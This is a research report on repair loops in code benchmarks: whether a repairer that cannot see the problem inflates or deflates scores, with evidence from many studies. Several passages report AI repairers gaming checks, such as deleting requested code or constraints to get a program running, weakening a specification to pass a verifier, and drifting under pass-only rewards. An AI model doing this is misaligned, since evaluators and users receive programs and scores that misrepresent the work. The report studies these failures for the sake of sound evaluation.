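Models then summarised programs from two benchmarks, and GPT-4o scored the summaries out of 100. On ClassEval, which consists of ordinary Python classes with descriptive names, GPT-4o's own score for describing whole classes fell from 87.3 to 58.7 without the names, and DeepSeek V3's fell from 87.7 to 76.7. On LiveCodeBench, which consists of contest problems, the names made much less difference. GPT-4o's score fell from 73.4 to 70.1, and Llama 4 Maverick's rose slightly. Contest programs tend to use names like `a` and `n` anyway, and their algorithms are often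 recognisable from the structure.

Optimisation code probably falls between the two. A variable name like `tonnes_by_rail` reveals something about the problem, but so do constraints that send one vehicle to each customer exactly once, whatever the variables are called.

Even a sparse repair prompt can include such clues. In *DS-STAR* (2025), a system that writes programs to answer questions about data, the prompt for debugging a solution contains the code, the error and a list of the available data files. The repairer needs the list to correct a wrong file name. But it would also learn from a file called `raw_material_limits.csv` that limits exist, even if the program never opened the file.

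### What the repairer already knows

The benchmark may also have been in the repairer's training data. The data-processing inequality still holds, because C′ depends on P only through C and E, but it can become useless as a safeguard. Identifying one problem in a benchmark of 100 takes less than seven bits, and the numbers in a crashed program will often contain that much. If only one problem in the benchmark maximises 3x + 2y, a repairer that has memorised the benchmark can identify the problem in case B and recall the missing limit, even though the limit isn't in the code.

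Current models remember some benchmarks. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that, for some tasks in that benchmark, a set of bugs from open-source software, every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem statement. OpenAI also found evidence that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen in training.

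*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) describes a test on a different set of coding tasks. Researchers gave Claude Fable 5 the first 40% of a block of code from a reference solution and asked it to continue. It reproduced 15.1% of the blocks almost word for word. But it also reproduced 14.5% of blocks from other code in the same repositories that was older than its training cutoff, so it didn't seem to have memorised the benchmark's solutions any more than that other code. Among models that had memorised at least ten repositories, none passed the tasks from those repositories measurably more often. Memory of a benchmark is therefore a risk for a blind repairer, but its effect on scores may vary a lot from one benchmark to another.

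A repairer that has never seen a problem may still guess what the program was meant to do. In *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2024) gave models subtly wrong programs without the problem statements and asked what each program would print for a given input. The models often gave the output that a correct program would have printed. They seem to have recognised what the program was for and overlooked what it did. GPT-4 made this mistake much less often than the others, which might mean that stronger models are better at following the code as written. The result doesn't show that they are worse at guessing the intent when they try.

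Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2023) report the most direct test of blind repair in *A Critical Review of Large Language Model on Software Engineering*. They took 151 faulty Java programs from programming contests held after ChatGPT's training cutoff and deleted the comments. They then gave ChatGPT each program and told it only that the program had a bug, without providing the problem, an error message or a test. ChatGPT fixed 109 of the programs within 35 attempts, including 22 of the 23 that didn't compile, 11 of the 22 that crashed, and 72 of the 102 that ran but gave wrong answers. That last figure appears to weaken the argument, because it suggests that a blind repairer can correct most wrong solutions.

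However, there are several reasons to think g would be much lower in a benchmark. Zhang and colleagues kept only programs that differed from a correct version by fewer than six tokens (the small units, such as names and symbols, that make up code), so every solution was nearly right already. They also ran each attempt against the contest's tests and stopped when one passed. This used the tests, which contain a lot of information about the problem, to select the winning attempt. A loop that stops as soon as the program runs doesn't get this help. On the first attempt, ChatGPT fixed 51 of the 151 programs. It did far worse on its own programs, which were further from correct, repairing only 2 of 13 even though it had the problem, the test failures and up to 30 rounds.

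One program was supposed to find the first double click, meaning two clicks no more than D apart. It tested whether the gap was less than D, when it should also have accepted a gap of exactly D. Both versions make sense as code, so the code alone could not show which was correct. ChatGPT didn't fix this program in the blind attempts, but did once it had the problem statement. Of the 42 programs still wrong after blind repair, it fixed 18 when given the problem statement.

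On familiar tasks, the problem statement may add very little. *Is ChatGPT the Ultimate Programming Assistant* (2023) found that ChatGPT could repair 84% of incorrect solutions to a set of programming assignments, given five attempts at each and, again, tests to identify a success. It did worse on most of the assignments when the problem description was added. One assignment was to find the k largest elements of a list, a task that a model can probably recognise from almost any attempt.

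So withholding the problem protects the score less when the missing part is conventional than when it is arbitrary, like a limit of two tonnes or the choice between "less than" and "at most". In the bottling-plant problem, a repairer might well guess that a machine can handle only one lot at a time, because almost every scheduling problem has that rule, but it is less likely to guess the no-wait rule. ChatGPT is now an old model, and current repairers are probably better at guessing both kinds of rule.

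### Would stripping comments or renaming variables help?

Deleting comments leaves names, numbers and structure unchanged. It may also make case C more common, because the repairer loses any comments that explain why a line matters.

Replacing names with neutral ones like `var1` removes another set of clues and may make it harder for the repairer to use its memory. Le and colleagues changed the inputs of known programs so that the old answers became wrong, then asked models what the programs would print. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o gave the old answer 13 times with the original names, 5 times with names that were hard to tell apart, and twice with misleading names.

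But renaming leaves the code's structure in place, and that is often enough for a model to recognise the algorithm. In *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (2026), random names reduced the share of algorithms that models found in source code by only 4 to 5 percentage points.

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, ran a test closer to blind repair. They gave models the opening lines of functions from HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, without the problem descriptions, and checked the models' completions with hidden tests. GPT-4o-mini got 88.2% right with the original names and 83.9% with neutral ones. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 did slightly better with neutral names, at 89.4% against 86.2%. So these models could usually continue a program correctly without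 the description or meaningful names.

Some of this may come from memory, since *Towards the Generalizability of Leveraging ChatGPT in APR via Self-enhancing* (2026) found signs that ChatGPT had memorised parts of HumanEval. The models also started from correct code, whereas a repairer in case B starts from a program with a piece missing. Even so, an evaluator can't rely on neutral names to hide a standard problem.

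Misleading names would be a bad choice because a repairer that misreads a program is more likely to damage it. In the same test, such names cut GPT-4o-mini's score to 73.2% and DeepSeek-Coder-V2's to 57.5%.

Neutral names may also do some of this damage. When Le and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the output of LiveCodeBench programs, it was right 82.9% of the time with the original names and 75.5% with neutral ones. If renaming makes the code harder to follow, it could raise d while lowering g. Suppose that, in the illustrative example, renaming cuts g from 0.05 to 0.02 but raises d from 0.05 to 0.10. It would then increase the error from −0.2 to −1.0 points.

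Renaming also has practical difficulties. The harness has to change the names in the error message to match the code, and restore the original names after the repair. It cannot rename library functions, because the repairer often has to fix a misspelt library call. Names in a program with a syntax error are also hard to change automatically, since the usual tools have to parse the program first.

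Neither measure removes what the repairer remembers from training. The evaluator can avoid this by writing new problems after the repairer's training cutoff and keeping them private. Changing the numbers in old problems may keep the repairer from recalling the right value for a missing limit, but the repairer can still recall that a limit belonged there.

An evaluator can also measure how often a blind repairer guesses a missing constraint. The evaluator deletes one constraint from each of a set of correctly formulated programs, adds a misspelt function call, and gives the programs to the repairer. The share returned with the right constraint is an estimate of g for that kind of mistake. Repeating the test with the constraint left in, and the misspelling sometimes placed on its line, gives an estimate of d. If the evaluator first changes the limits in the problems and the repairer keeps restoring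 the old published values, the repairer has probably memorized the benchmark.

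## What goes wrong when the repairer does not know the problem?

A repairer that cannot see the problem can fail in two ways, and either can deprive the tested model of a point it earned. It may get the program running but change what the program computes, which is known as meaning drift. Or it may fail to get the program running because the fix depends on information that appears only in the problem. A more cautious repairer causes meaning drift less often but leaves more programs broken.

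There is little direct evidence on either loss. The closest comes from ChatGPT's repairs of Java contest programs without seeing the problem, but most of the programs it failed to fix had run and produced a wrong answer. A loop that repairs only crashes would not have sent those programs to the repairer. The other evidence comes from systems that differ in at least one important way from a benchmark loop that hides the problem from the repairer.

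### Repairs that change the meaning

*Automatic Syntax Error Repair for Discrete Controller Synthesis using Large Language Model* (Ishimizu, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2025) studied something close to problem-blind repair. Discrete controller synthesis automatically generates a controller from a formal description of a system and its requirements. Engineers write these descriptions in specialised languages, where a single punctuation mark can change the system's structure.

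Ishimizu and colleagues took eight working descriptions of things like aircraft landings and a bidding process, inserted 71 spelling and grammar errors, and asked GPT-4.1 to repair them. For grammar errors, the prompt contained the faulty code, the compiler's message, the rules of the language and some worked examples. The researchers don't list a plain-language description of the intended system as part of that prompt.

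When an error survived several attempts, GPT-4.1 often started changing parts that were already right. In one case it replaced the round brackets in a correct line with square ones, which made the line invalid. A compiler catches that error, but GPT-4.1 also made some changes that were valid but wrong, which a compiler doesn't catch. Ishimizu and colleagues warn that a model may even remove or rewrite whole blocks of logic to get rid of an error.

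They observed this drift but did not count how often it occurred. They treated a repair as successful if the result compiled, and they acknowledge that this may overstate how well the tool works. Since they had inserted the errors themselves, they could have counted the cases of drift by comparing each repair with the original code.

A higher limit on repair rounds should let the repairer fix more programs, but it also gives it more chances to damage correct code. Ishimizu and colleagues gave up on a grammar error after four failed attempts in a row, while some systems for optimisation problems allow twelve or more.

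### Infeasible programs

Meaning drift is especially hard to notice when the repairer is trying to make an infeasible program feasible. Suppose the program for the two-product plant contains both x ≤ 2, for the raw material, and x ≥ 3, for a customer's order. No plan satisfies both, so the solver reports that the program is infeasible. At least three different problems could have led to this program:

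- The plant has raw material for 20 tonnes, and the tested model dropped a zero. The best plan earns 12.
- The customer ordered three tonnes of the two products together, so the constraint should have been x + y ≥ 3. The best plan earns 10.
- The program is right and the plant can't fill the order. The correct answer is that no plan exists.

A blind repairer gets the same code and the same solver status in all three cases. If it deletes x ≤ 2, the program returns 12, which is right only for the first problem, and if it deletes x ≥ 3, the program returns 10, which is right only for the second. Either deletion changes the status from "infeasible" to "optimal", so an "optimal" status is no evidence that the repairer removed the right constraint.

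*OptiRepair* (Ao, Simchi-Levi and Wang, 2026) tested 22 language models on repairs of this kind. The researchers inserted one of ten common mistakes into each of a set of working supply-chain models, then had the language models try to repair them. The repairer could get from the solver a minimal set of conflicting constraints, meaning a set whose conflict would end if any one constraint were removed.

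Such a set narrows the search but doesn't identify the mistake. If an inventory balance conflicts with a capacity limit, the capacity may be too low, the demand too high or the delivery time wrong. Relaxing the capacity limit can end the conflict in any of these cases, but it may also let one stage of the supply chain order ten times what it can physically handle.

Ao and colleagues therefore added five checks based on inventory theory, such as whether orders vary too much from one period to the next. On average, the 22 models made 27.6% of the problems feasible, and 76.3% of those repairs passed the checks that applied. They describe this as roughly one in four feasible repairs violating supply-chain theory. That probably understates the quality of the repairs, because three models did badly in the second stage by not following the required response format. The other 19 had an average pass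 rate of 86.7%, so closer to one in eight of their repairs failed. But the models had up to three chances to correct a repair after learning which check it had failed, so their first repairs were presumably worse.

These repairers also had a description of the intended supply chain, so the results show that a repairer can restore feasibility in the wrong way even when it knows the problem. The experiment did not measure how much more often a repairer that did not know the problem would do this.

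The simplest policy for a repair loop that cannot see the problem is to accept "infeasible" as the program's answer, as ORThought does. Even then, a program may crash if it reads the value of x after the solver has found no solution, because there is no value to return. The safe repair is to make the program report the solver's status, but a repairer told only to get the program running might relax a constraint instead.

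### Needless edits

Knowing the problem doesn't stop a repairer from changing too much. *PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,205 Python programs with single-line bugs. The models saw the problem description and the faulty program, but no tests or error messages, and were told to make minimal edits. GPT-5.6 Sol repaired 86.1% of the programs. It changed 4.1 lines on average, and only 61.5% of the lines it changed needed changing.

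Zhan and colleagues also gave the models 1,512 correct programs with the same prompt, which wrongly implied that there was something to fix. GPT-5.6 Sol returned 48.0% of them unchanged, and 9.3% of its versions failed the tests. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the figures were 39.7% and 21.5%.

Rewarding coding models only for passing tests, a common way to train them, may contribute to this. When the researchers trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, with this reward, it repaired more of the faulty programs, but the share of correct programs it left alone fell from 30.6% to 19.3%.

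These rates don't transfer directly to crashed programs, because a false claim that a program has a bug probably leads the repairer to do more damage than an error message that points to a real one. Still, a crashed program with a sound formulation is mostly correct, so there is a lot of working code to break. If a blind repairer spoiled 9.3% of sound programs instead of the 5% in the earlier example, the score would be 0.7 points too low instead of 0.2.

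*Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* measured the same kind of damage in optimisation programs, again with repairers that saw the problem. With the simple repair prompt, DeepSeek V4 Flash broke 0.3% of the right outputs. Two more elaborate procedures, one with step-by-step checking in a single response and one with separate stages for diagnosis, repair and audit, corrected more of the wrong outputs but broke 2.8% and 8.4% of the right ones.

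These figures count an output as broken only if its answer became wrong. They would miss a repair that deleted a constraint without changing the best solution, because the answer would still be right. The deletion wouldn't affect the score on that problem, but it would matter if the evaluator reused the program with different data.

### Crashes that need more than the code

Some crashes can't be repaired from the code and the error message alone. Suppose a program contains the constraint `x <= limit` but never defines `limit`. Python's error message gives the missing name, but its value appears only in the problem statement. A repairer that can't see the problem can only invent a value or leave the program broken. Leaving it broken is better, because an invented value turns a visible failure into a wrong answer that looks like the tested model's own.

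Systems meant to produce working programs usually deal with this by consulting the problem. In *OptiLoop*, the diagnosis step uses the problem, the formulation, the code and evidence from a trial run to decide whether a program needs a code fix or a new formulation. In the published algorithm, the step that fixes the code receives only the code and the evidence, and it typically changes one or two lines. The step that corrects the formulation receives the problem again.

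The diagnosis step needs access to the problem because many of the faults it looks for don't cause a crash. For example, a program may apply a cost to a fixed quantity instead of to the decision the cost should influence. The program still runs and returns a plausible plan, so finding the mistake requires comparing the program with the problem or with how it should behave.

*TriVAL* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule to decide what to fix. When a program crashes, a code agent edits it using the execution feedback, for up to 20 rounds. This agent has seen the problem, because it wrote the program from the problem and the formulation. Once the program runs, a validator compares it with the problem, the formulation and the solver's result. If the code departs from the formulation, the validator attributes the error to the code. If the code matches the formulation but the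 result is still abnormal, it attributes the error to the formulation, which the system then revises.

Fang and colleagues checked that the problems in their benchmark have solutions, so it is reasonable there to treat an infeasible result as an error in the formulation. On a benchmark that includes impossible problems, the same rule could lead the repairer to replace a correct answer of "infeasible" with a wrong plan.

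An evaluator could adapt *OptiLoop*'s division of labour by having a judge read the problem and tell a blind repairer only "fix the code" or "stop", which would give the repairer at most one bit of information per round. But a benchmark that measures formulation may not need a judge, because a wrong formulation will normally still score zero after a blind repair, as it should. *OptiLoop* and *TriVAL* have to separate formulation errors from coding errors because they are meant to produce a correct program in either case.

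### Missing context that isn't the problem

A repairer can also fail because it doesn't know enough about the software it is working with. In *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents*, Au, Acherjee and colleagues (2026) found this problem with AIDE, an agent that builds machine-learning models by trying many versions of a program in a branching search. They ran AIDE with GPT-5-mini ten times on each of nine prediction tasks, and only 73 of the 90 runs (81%) produced a valid submission.

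When one of AIDE's programs crashed, only the next attempt in the same branch received the error message. AIDE then ran into the same bug in other branches and had to fix it again. One such bug came from passing the `verbose_eval` option to a function that didn't accept it.

Au and colleagues added a debugging consultant, which records each error, the fixes that failed and any that worked, and adds them to later prompts. All 90 runs then produced a valid submission. The number of gold medals, given for scoring in the top 10% of the human leaderboard, rose from 22 to 38. Repeated encounters with known bugs fell from 46% of attempts to 7.8%, and the share of bugs that AIDE fixed on the first try rose from 41.4% to 72.4%.

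Besides the problem statement, the missing context included which library calls worked on that machine and lessons from other branches. Better repairs accounted for only part of the improvement, because the consultant also warned the model about known bugs before it wrote new code and stopped branches that ran out of time.

Ishimizu and colleagues also found that GPT-4.1 made better repairs when it had more information. It fixed 57% of the grammar errors with only a basic instruction and 64% when given the rules of the language and the examples. Its precision, roughly the share of its changes that worked, rose from 52% to 82%.

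An evaluator can make a blind repairer more capable, without showing it the problem, by giving it library versions, current function signatures and a list of common errors with their fixes. METR would probably count the failures that such a list prevents as spurious. The evaluator should finalise the list before testing any models, because a list that grows during the evaluation would give an advantage to the model tested last.

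### Safeguards on edits

The easiest safeguard is to tell the repairer to make minimal edits, but this doesn't detect needless edits, and the ones Zhan and colleagues measured happened despite such an instruction. The wording of the instruction matters. When they told models to check first whether a program had a bug, and to return it unchanged if it didn't, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash left 74.0% of correct programs unchanged, up from 39.7%, and broke 10.0%, down from 21.5%. An equivalent instruction for a crashed program might say that everything apart from the reported error may well be correct, though Zhan and colleagues did not test that wording.

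A harness can also reject any repair that changes more than a set number of lines. This catches a repairer that rewrites the program, but not one that deletes a constraint, which may take only one line. It would also reject a good repair that corrects the same misspelt function name in thirty places. Zhan and colleagues found that an edit's size only weakly predicts whether it is right. In two small models, the correlation between smaller edits and passing the tests was only 0.13 and 0.14, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

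Comparing the constraints before and after a repair is more informative. The harness lists the constraints and the objective in both versions and flags any that the repairer has added, removed or altered. This would catch a repairer that deleted x ≤ 2 to stop a crash on that line. It has several weaknesses:

- A crashed program often hasn't finished building its model, so the harness may have to compare the text of the code. It could then miss a repair that leaves `x <= limit` alone but changes `limit = 2` to `limit = 20` elsewhere.
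- A harmless change in how the code expresses a constraint can look like a change of meaning.
- The comparison shows that a constraint has changed, but not whether the old version was the mistake.

A stricter approach is to specify which code the repairer may not change. Verified-programming benchmarks, in which a model writes code or hints so that a checker can prove a program correct, need such a rule because a model could otherwise pass by weakening the specification. The harness can compare the specification with the original and reject any answer that changes it.

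*Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* similarly restricts each local repair with what it calls a contract, which lists the places the repairer may edit, the content it has to preserve and the effect the edit should have. The system keeps the old version unless the new one runs and passes an audit. When the researchers replaced these contracts with ordinary rewriting, the share of correct outputs that the system broke rose from 0.6% to 1.1%, and the share of wrong outputs that it fixed fell from 36.9% to 24.4%. The restrictions therefore seem to have made the repairs both safer and more effective.

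Those contracts rely on evidence from the problem. A repair loop that cannot see the problem would need a fixed rule instead, such as protecting the data, the constraints and the objective. If a constraint line crashes, the rule has to let the repairer correct the function name while protecting the expression `x <= 2` on the same line.

Checks like those Ao and colleagues used test the solution instead of the code, so they can catch a changed number that a text comparison would miss. But someone has to write them for each kind of problem, and telling the repairer which check failed would reveal something about the problem.

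If the check rejects a bad repair of a sound program, the program still scores zero unless the repairer gets another try. The check's more immediate benefit is to stop a repairer from adding a constraint that the tested model left out. But each good repair that the check rejects by mistake loses the tested model a point. In the earlier numerical example, suppose a check cut the share of wrong solutions that the blind repairer makes right from 5% to 1% and raised the share of sound programs lost from 5% to 9%. The score would go from 0.2 points too low to 1.0 points too low.

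### Showing the formulation but not the problem

The evaluator could instead give the repairer the tested model's formulation and still withhold the problem. This would help with several of the failures above. If the code never defines `limit`, the formulation may contain the value. If the program crashes on the line with x ≤ 2, the formulation shows that the constraint has to stay. If the program is infeasible because it contains both x ≤ 2 and x ≥ 3, the repairer can check whether the formulation contains both. If it does, the repairer should leave them alone. If the formulation has x + y ≥ 3 instead of x ≥ 3, the repairer can correct the code.

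Fang and colleagues' validator uses the same rule to decide that the code is at fault, but here the repairer can apply it without seeing the problem. This also keeps most of the protection against undeserved credit, because the repairer still can't look up a constraint that the tested model never wrote down.

However, the repairer can now fix coding mistakes that didn't cause the crash, as ORThought's can. That is not acceptable if the benchmark also measures coding, but it is if the benchmark measures only formulation. Even then, the evaluator would need to compare every program with its formulation, including those that ran without an error, so that crashing doesn't become an advantage.

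The formulation and the code can also disagree because the code is better. A tested model may omit the limit on x from its formulation but include it in the program. A repairer told to make the code match the formulation would delete that correct constraint. It would be safer to let the repairer use the formulation to fill gaps and correct contradictions, but not to remove anything.

*TriVAL* first writes a list of facts and interpretations taken from the problem, and then a mathematical formulation with parameters, variables, constraints and an objective. The list is close to a summary of the problem, so an evaluator who wants to keep the problem from the repairer should give it only the mathematical formulation.

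There is little evidence on how well this would work. When Fang and colleagues removed the validator that compares the code with the formulation, accuracy on the industrial problems in IndustryOR fell by between 2.0 and 6.1 percentage points, depending on which other validators were in use. But that validator also had access to the problem and could trigger a new formulation, so the result doesn't isolate the value of the formulation.

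If a benchmark measures formulation and already asks for it separately, showing the repairer the formulation as well as the code is probably better than showing it only the code. The formulation supplies much of the information a blind repairer lacks, and nearly all of it is the tested model's own work. An evaluator could check this by giving one repairer the same crashed programs three times, with the code alone, with the formulation, and with the full problem. The evaluator would then compare how many sound programs still fail to give the right answer after repair, and how many wrong ones now give it.

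## How much do scores rise with repair, and which errors does it fix?

Published repair loops raise scores by between almost nothing and 30 percentage points, and most of the gain usually comes in the first round or two. Models fix crashes more reliably than wrong answers, but wrong answers are far more common on many benchmarks, so fixing them can still account for most of the gain. In nearly all of these studies the repairer saw the problem, so the gains don't directly show what a repairer that can't see it would achieve, though some of the studies do put limits on that.

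### Seven models and up to four repairs

In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Johin Johny Arimbur gave seven models 164 problems from HumanEval and 257 from MBPP. When a program failed the benchmark's tests, the model received the problem, its latest program and the error message, and tried again, up to four times. Every model's score rose, by 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points on HumanEval and 16.0 to 30.0 points on MBPP.

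The table gives the percentage of problems solved after each round for three of the models. Arimbur calculated the gains from the unrounded figures.

| Round | Llama 3.1 8B, HumanEval | Gemini 2.5 Flash, HumanEval | Gemini 2.5 Pro, HumanEval | Llama 3.1 8B, MBPP | Gemini 2.5 Flash, MBPP | Gemini 2.5 Pro, MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First try | 67.1 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 55.6 | 63.8 | 66.5 |
| Round 1 | 73.2 | 95.7 | 82.9 | 66.9 | 86.8 | 85.2 |
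| Round 2 | 75.6 | 95.7 | 86.6 | 69.6 | 91.8 | 89.1 |
| Round 3 | 76.2 | 96.3 | 89.6 | 70.8 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| Round 4 | 76.8 | 96.3 | 90.2 | 71.6 | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Gain in points | 9.8 | 9.8 | 17.1 | 16.0 | 30.0 | 25.7 |

Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash each gained 9.8 points on HumanEval by fixing 16 programs. But Llama started with 54 failures and Gemini with 22, so Llama fixed 30% of its failures and Gemini fixed 73%. The gain in points depends on both how many programs fail at first and how good the model is at fixing them.

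The first two rounds of repair produced between 76% and 95% of the total gain. *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, which had to add error handling to existing code. The model was allowed up to four repairs and solved most tasks in the first round.

Harder problems can take more rounds of repair. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, Zhang and Kothari (2026) gave four models ten attempts at each of the 32 problems from the programming site LeetCode that the models had failed most often. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, kept improving over many rounds, while the other two often levelled off after one or two.

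The gain also depends on the repair prompt. Most of Arimbur's results come from the minimal prompt described earlier, which raised Llama 3.3 70B's score by 6.7 points over two rounds. When the prompt also told the model to work out the cause of the error step by step, the gain was 12.2 points. Some of that difference may be noise, because the model's first-try score also varied between runs.

### Crashes are easier to fix than wrong answers

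On HumanEval, the models repaired about 77% of name errors, in which a program uses a variable or function that doesn't exist, and about 66% of syntax errors. They repaired only about 45% of assertion errors, in which the program runs but fails a test, probably because a name error message contains the missing name, while an assertion error may show little more than that the output was wrong. On MBPP, where the problems are shorter, the models repaired about 63% of assertion errors.

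Three of the cases Arimbur describes show how different these repairs can be:

- Llama 3.3 70B made a name error and fixed it in one round. A problem-blind repairer might well have done the same.
- Llama 3.1 8B failed the tests on its first try and in the next two rounds, then found a correct solution in the third round. A loop that repairs only crashes would never have started.
- Llama 4 Scout went from a type error to a wrong answer, then to another type error, and then to a correct program. A crash-only loop would have stopped at the wrong answer.

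All three count equally towards the gain. The experiment measures how many more problems a model solves when it is given the problem and the results of the scoring tests. It doesn't separate fixing slips from rethinking the solution, or show how many problems the model would have solved with another fresh attempt.

*FeedbackEval* suggests that a model with a description of the task can repair many programs without a useful error message. Five older models repaired 53.1% of faulty programs in one round when the feedback said only that the code was wrong, and 49.2% when it came from a tool that checks code without running it. Removing the description of what the function should do caused one of the sharpest drops in performance. This is close to a direct comparison of repair with and without the problem, but many of the faulty programs ran and gave wrong answers instead of crashing, so the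 drop for crashes alone may be smaller.

### When the loop makes up for a fault in the harness

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest HumanEval gain partly because its first score was misleadingly low. The model sometimes left its reasoning in its response, and the harness failed to separate the reasoning from the code.

With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3 32B scored 87.8% before repair and 92.7% after. In a separate run with reasoning on, it scored 75.0% before and 89.0% after. Arimbur attributes the lower initial score to reasoning text that got into the code and caused syntax errors. Turning reasoning on therefore seemed to lower the score by 12.8 points before repair but only 3.7 after. The gain from repair was almost three times as large with reasoning on, but much of that gain came from removing text that the harness should have removed.

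Faults in how a harness extracts code from a model's answer can affect scores more than repair does. In *CodeTransBenchmark*, Kowalczuk, Weißl and colleagues (2026) had models translate programs from one programming language to another. Codestral scored 23.7% when the harness removed only the formatting marks around the code, and 56.3% when it also used a set of rules to tell code from explanation. The rules thus added 32.6 points, while a subsequent round of repair added 14.0.

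An evaluator should therefore check how the harness extracts code before adding a repair loop. A repairer that can't see the problem could delete a stray paragraph of reasoning, but it would use up repair rounds on a fault that fixed rules can often handle. The resulting score gain would also reflect the harness more than the tested model.

### Wrong answers behind compile errors

Kowalczuk and colleagues gave five models one chance to repair their own failed translations. All five came from one family based on Mistral AI's models and were small enough to run locally. Each repair prompt included the original program, the failed translation and the error. If the translation had failed a test, the prompt also included the input, the expected output and the actual output. The original program serves as the problem here because it defines what the translation should do.

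The five models gained 7.2 points on average, with gains from 3.1 to 14.0. The table shows how outcomes changed for the two models that gained most, as percentages of all translations.

| Outcome | Codestral before | Codestral after | Mixtral before | Mixtral after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 56.3 | 70.3 | 23.1 | 33.2 |
| Did not compile | 13.9 | 8.7 | 48.0 | 40.7 |
| Crashed or ran out of time | 20.2 | 12.9 | 14.7 | 12.0 |
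| Wrong answer | 9.6 | 8.0 | 14.2 | 14.1 |

Mixtral's share of wrong answers hardly changed. It may have fixed very few of them, or it may have fixed many while a similar number of crashed programs began running but gave wrong answers. We can't tell which from the published totals, because they don't show what happened to each program.

The effect of repair is easier to see in the smallest of the three datasets, which has 14 hand-written tasks on manipulating bits. Codestral translated each task in four language pairs, for a total of 56 translations. Going by the percentages, repair cut the number that failed to compile, crashed or ran out of time from 19 to 10, while correct translations rose from 31 to 36 and wrong answers from 6 to 10. Programs that were already correct weren't repaired, so at least four of the 19 failed ones must have turned into wrong answers.

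Those four may have had faulty logic from the start, or Codestral may have broken them during repair. Kowalczuk and colleagues describe cases where the logic was already faulty. The Go compiler rejects programs with unused imports or variables, and Codestral could often remove these, but some of the programs then turned out to have logical errors. This helps an evaluator who wants to measure the original solution, because the repair exposes its logical errors. A loop that also repairs wrong answers would go on to fix some of these programs.

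Repair also made some programs worse. On the AVATAR dataset, the share of Dolphin-Mistral's translations that failed to compile rose from 51.2% to 70.8%, while the share that were correct rose by less than one percentage point. Kowalczuk and colleagues blame new syntax errors and the limited amount of text the model can take in at once.

### A small model that repairs other models' code

In most of the studies above, the tested model repaired its own code. In *SLMFix*, Fu, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used a separate repairer with only 500 million parameters, far smaller than the models whose code it repaired. They trained it to fix errors in four specialised languages, including SQL, for querying databases, and Ansible, for setting up computers. A tool checks each program for errors. If it finds any, the repairer gets the user's request, the program and the tool's feedback, and returns a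 new version. The repairer is problem-aware because it sees the request, but it acts only on errors the tool can detect.

In Ansible, the small repairer raised the share of GPT-5.4 mini's programs that passed the check from 25.0% to 92.5%. When GPT-5.4 mini tried to correct its own programs, the share reached only 36.7%. For Qwen3-Coder 30B, the small repairer raised the share from 44.6% to 94.0%.

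But the Ansible check covers only things like syntax, types and missing arguments, so a program can pass and still do the wrong thing. Fu and colleagues also scored how closely each program matched a reference program, from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4 mini's average fell slightly, from 0.32 to 0.31, even though far more of its programs passed the check. Qwen3-Coder's rose from 0.30 to 0.32. This measure rejects many programs that work, but the small changes suggest that most of the programs that began passing the check did not become correct.

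Some repairs removed most of the program. One request was for a script to edit a system file, update a list of software packages and install a download tool. The original script attempted all three, but the repaired one only edited the file, even though the repairer could see the request.

The way Fu and colleagues trained the repairer helps explain this. They normally rewarded it both for passing the check and for matching the reference program. When they rewarded a version only for passing, the share of its Ansible programs that passed rose from 94.3% to 99.0%, but the average match fell from 0.35 to 0.21. An evaluator who chooses a repairer by how often it gets programs to run could therefore choose one that deletes the code causing errors.

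The SQL results come closer to a benchmark score, because Fu and colleagues ran the queries and tested their results. Before repair, 99.3% of GPT-5.4 mini's queries ran, but only 67.6% passed the tests. Fixing all the queries that didn't run could have added at most about 0.7 points, and the actual gain was zero. Repair had more room to help Granite-3.3 8B, because almost 10% of its queries didn't run. It got another 3.6% of all the model's queries to run and raised the test score by 1.3 points, so roughly one in three of the newly running queries was right.

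### How much of the gain could a blind repairer produce?

A crash-only loop repairs programs that crash and leaves wrong answers unchanged. In such a loop, a problem-blind repairer could match at most the part of a problem-aware repairer's gain that came from crashed programs. It would probably gain less, because a problem-aware repairer can also correct the solution while fixing the crash.

The clearest figures come from Zhang and Kothari, who counted 1,489 failures across all rounds, 63 of them crashes (compile or runtime errors). The next attempt passed more tests in 500 cases, 43 of which followed a crash. So crashes account for at most 8.6% of the improvements, even though the models improved on 68% of crashes and only 34% of wrong answers. The share could be quite different on an ordinary benchmark, because these problems were unusually hard and an attempt can pass more tests without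 solving the problem.

In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, assertion errors were the most common failure on first HumanEval attempts for all seven models. The models failed 229 first attempts and eventually repaired 119 of them, or 52%. If they repaired 45% of assertion errors and between 66% and 77% of all other errors, then the other errors account for roughly a third to two-fifths of the repairs, including repairs of programs that the harness had extracted badly. This estimate could be well off, because it assumes that type errors, timeouts and other failures were about as easy to fix as name and syntax errors.

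At least 32% of Codestral's gain from repair came from fixing translations that failed to compile, crashed or ran out of time. Wrong answers made up 9.6% of its translations before repair, so even if the model had fixed all of them, the remaining 4.5 points of its 14.0-point gain must have come from those other failures. The true share could be as high as 100%. For the other four models, the initial share of wrong answers exceeds the total gain, so the totals set no useful limit.

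In the SQL experiment, repair raised scores by at most 1.3 points. The whole gain came from queries that had failed the check, because the repairer worked only on those. A repairer that couldn't see the user's request could therefore, in principle, have produced the same gain. The results don't show how much seeing the request helped.

The share of failures that are crashes also sets a limit on what a blind repairer can do, and this share varies a lot:

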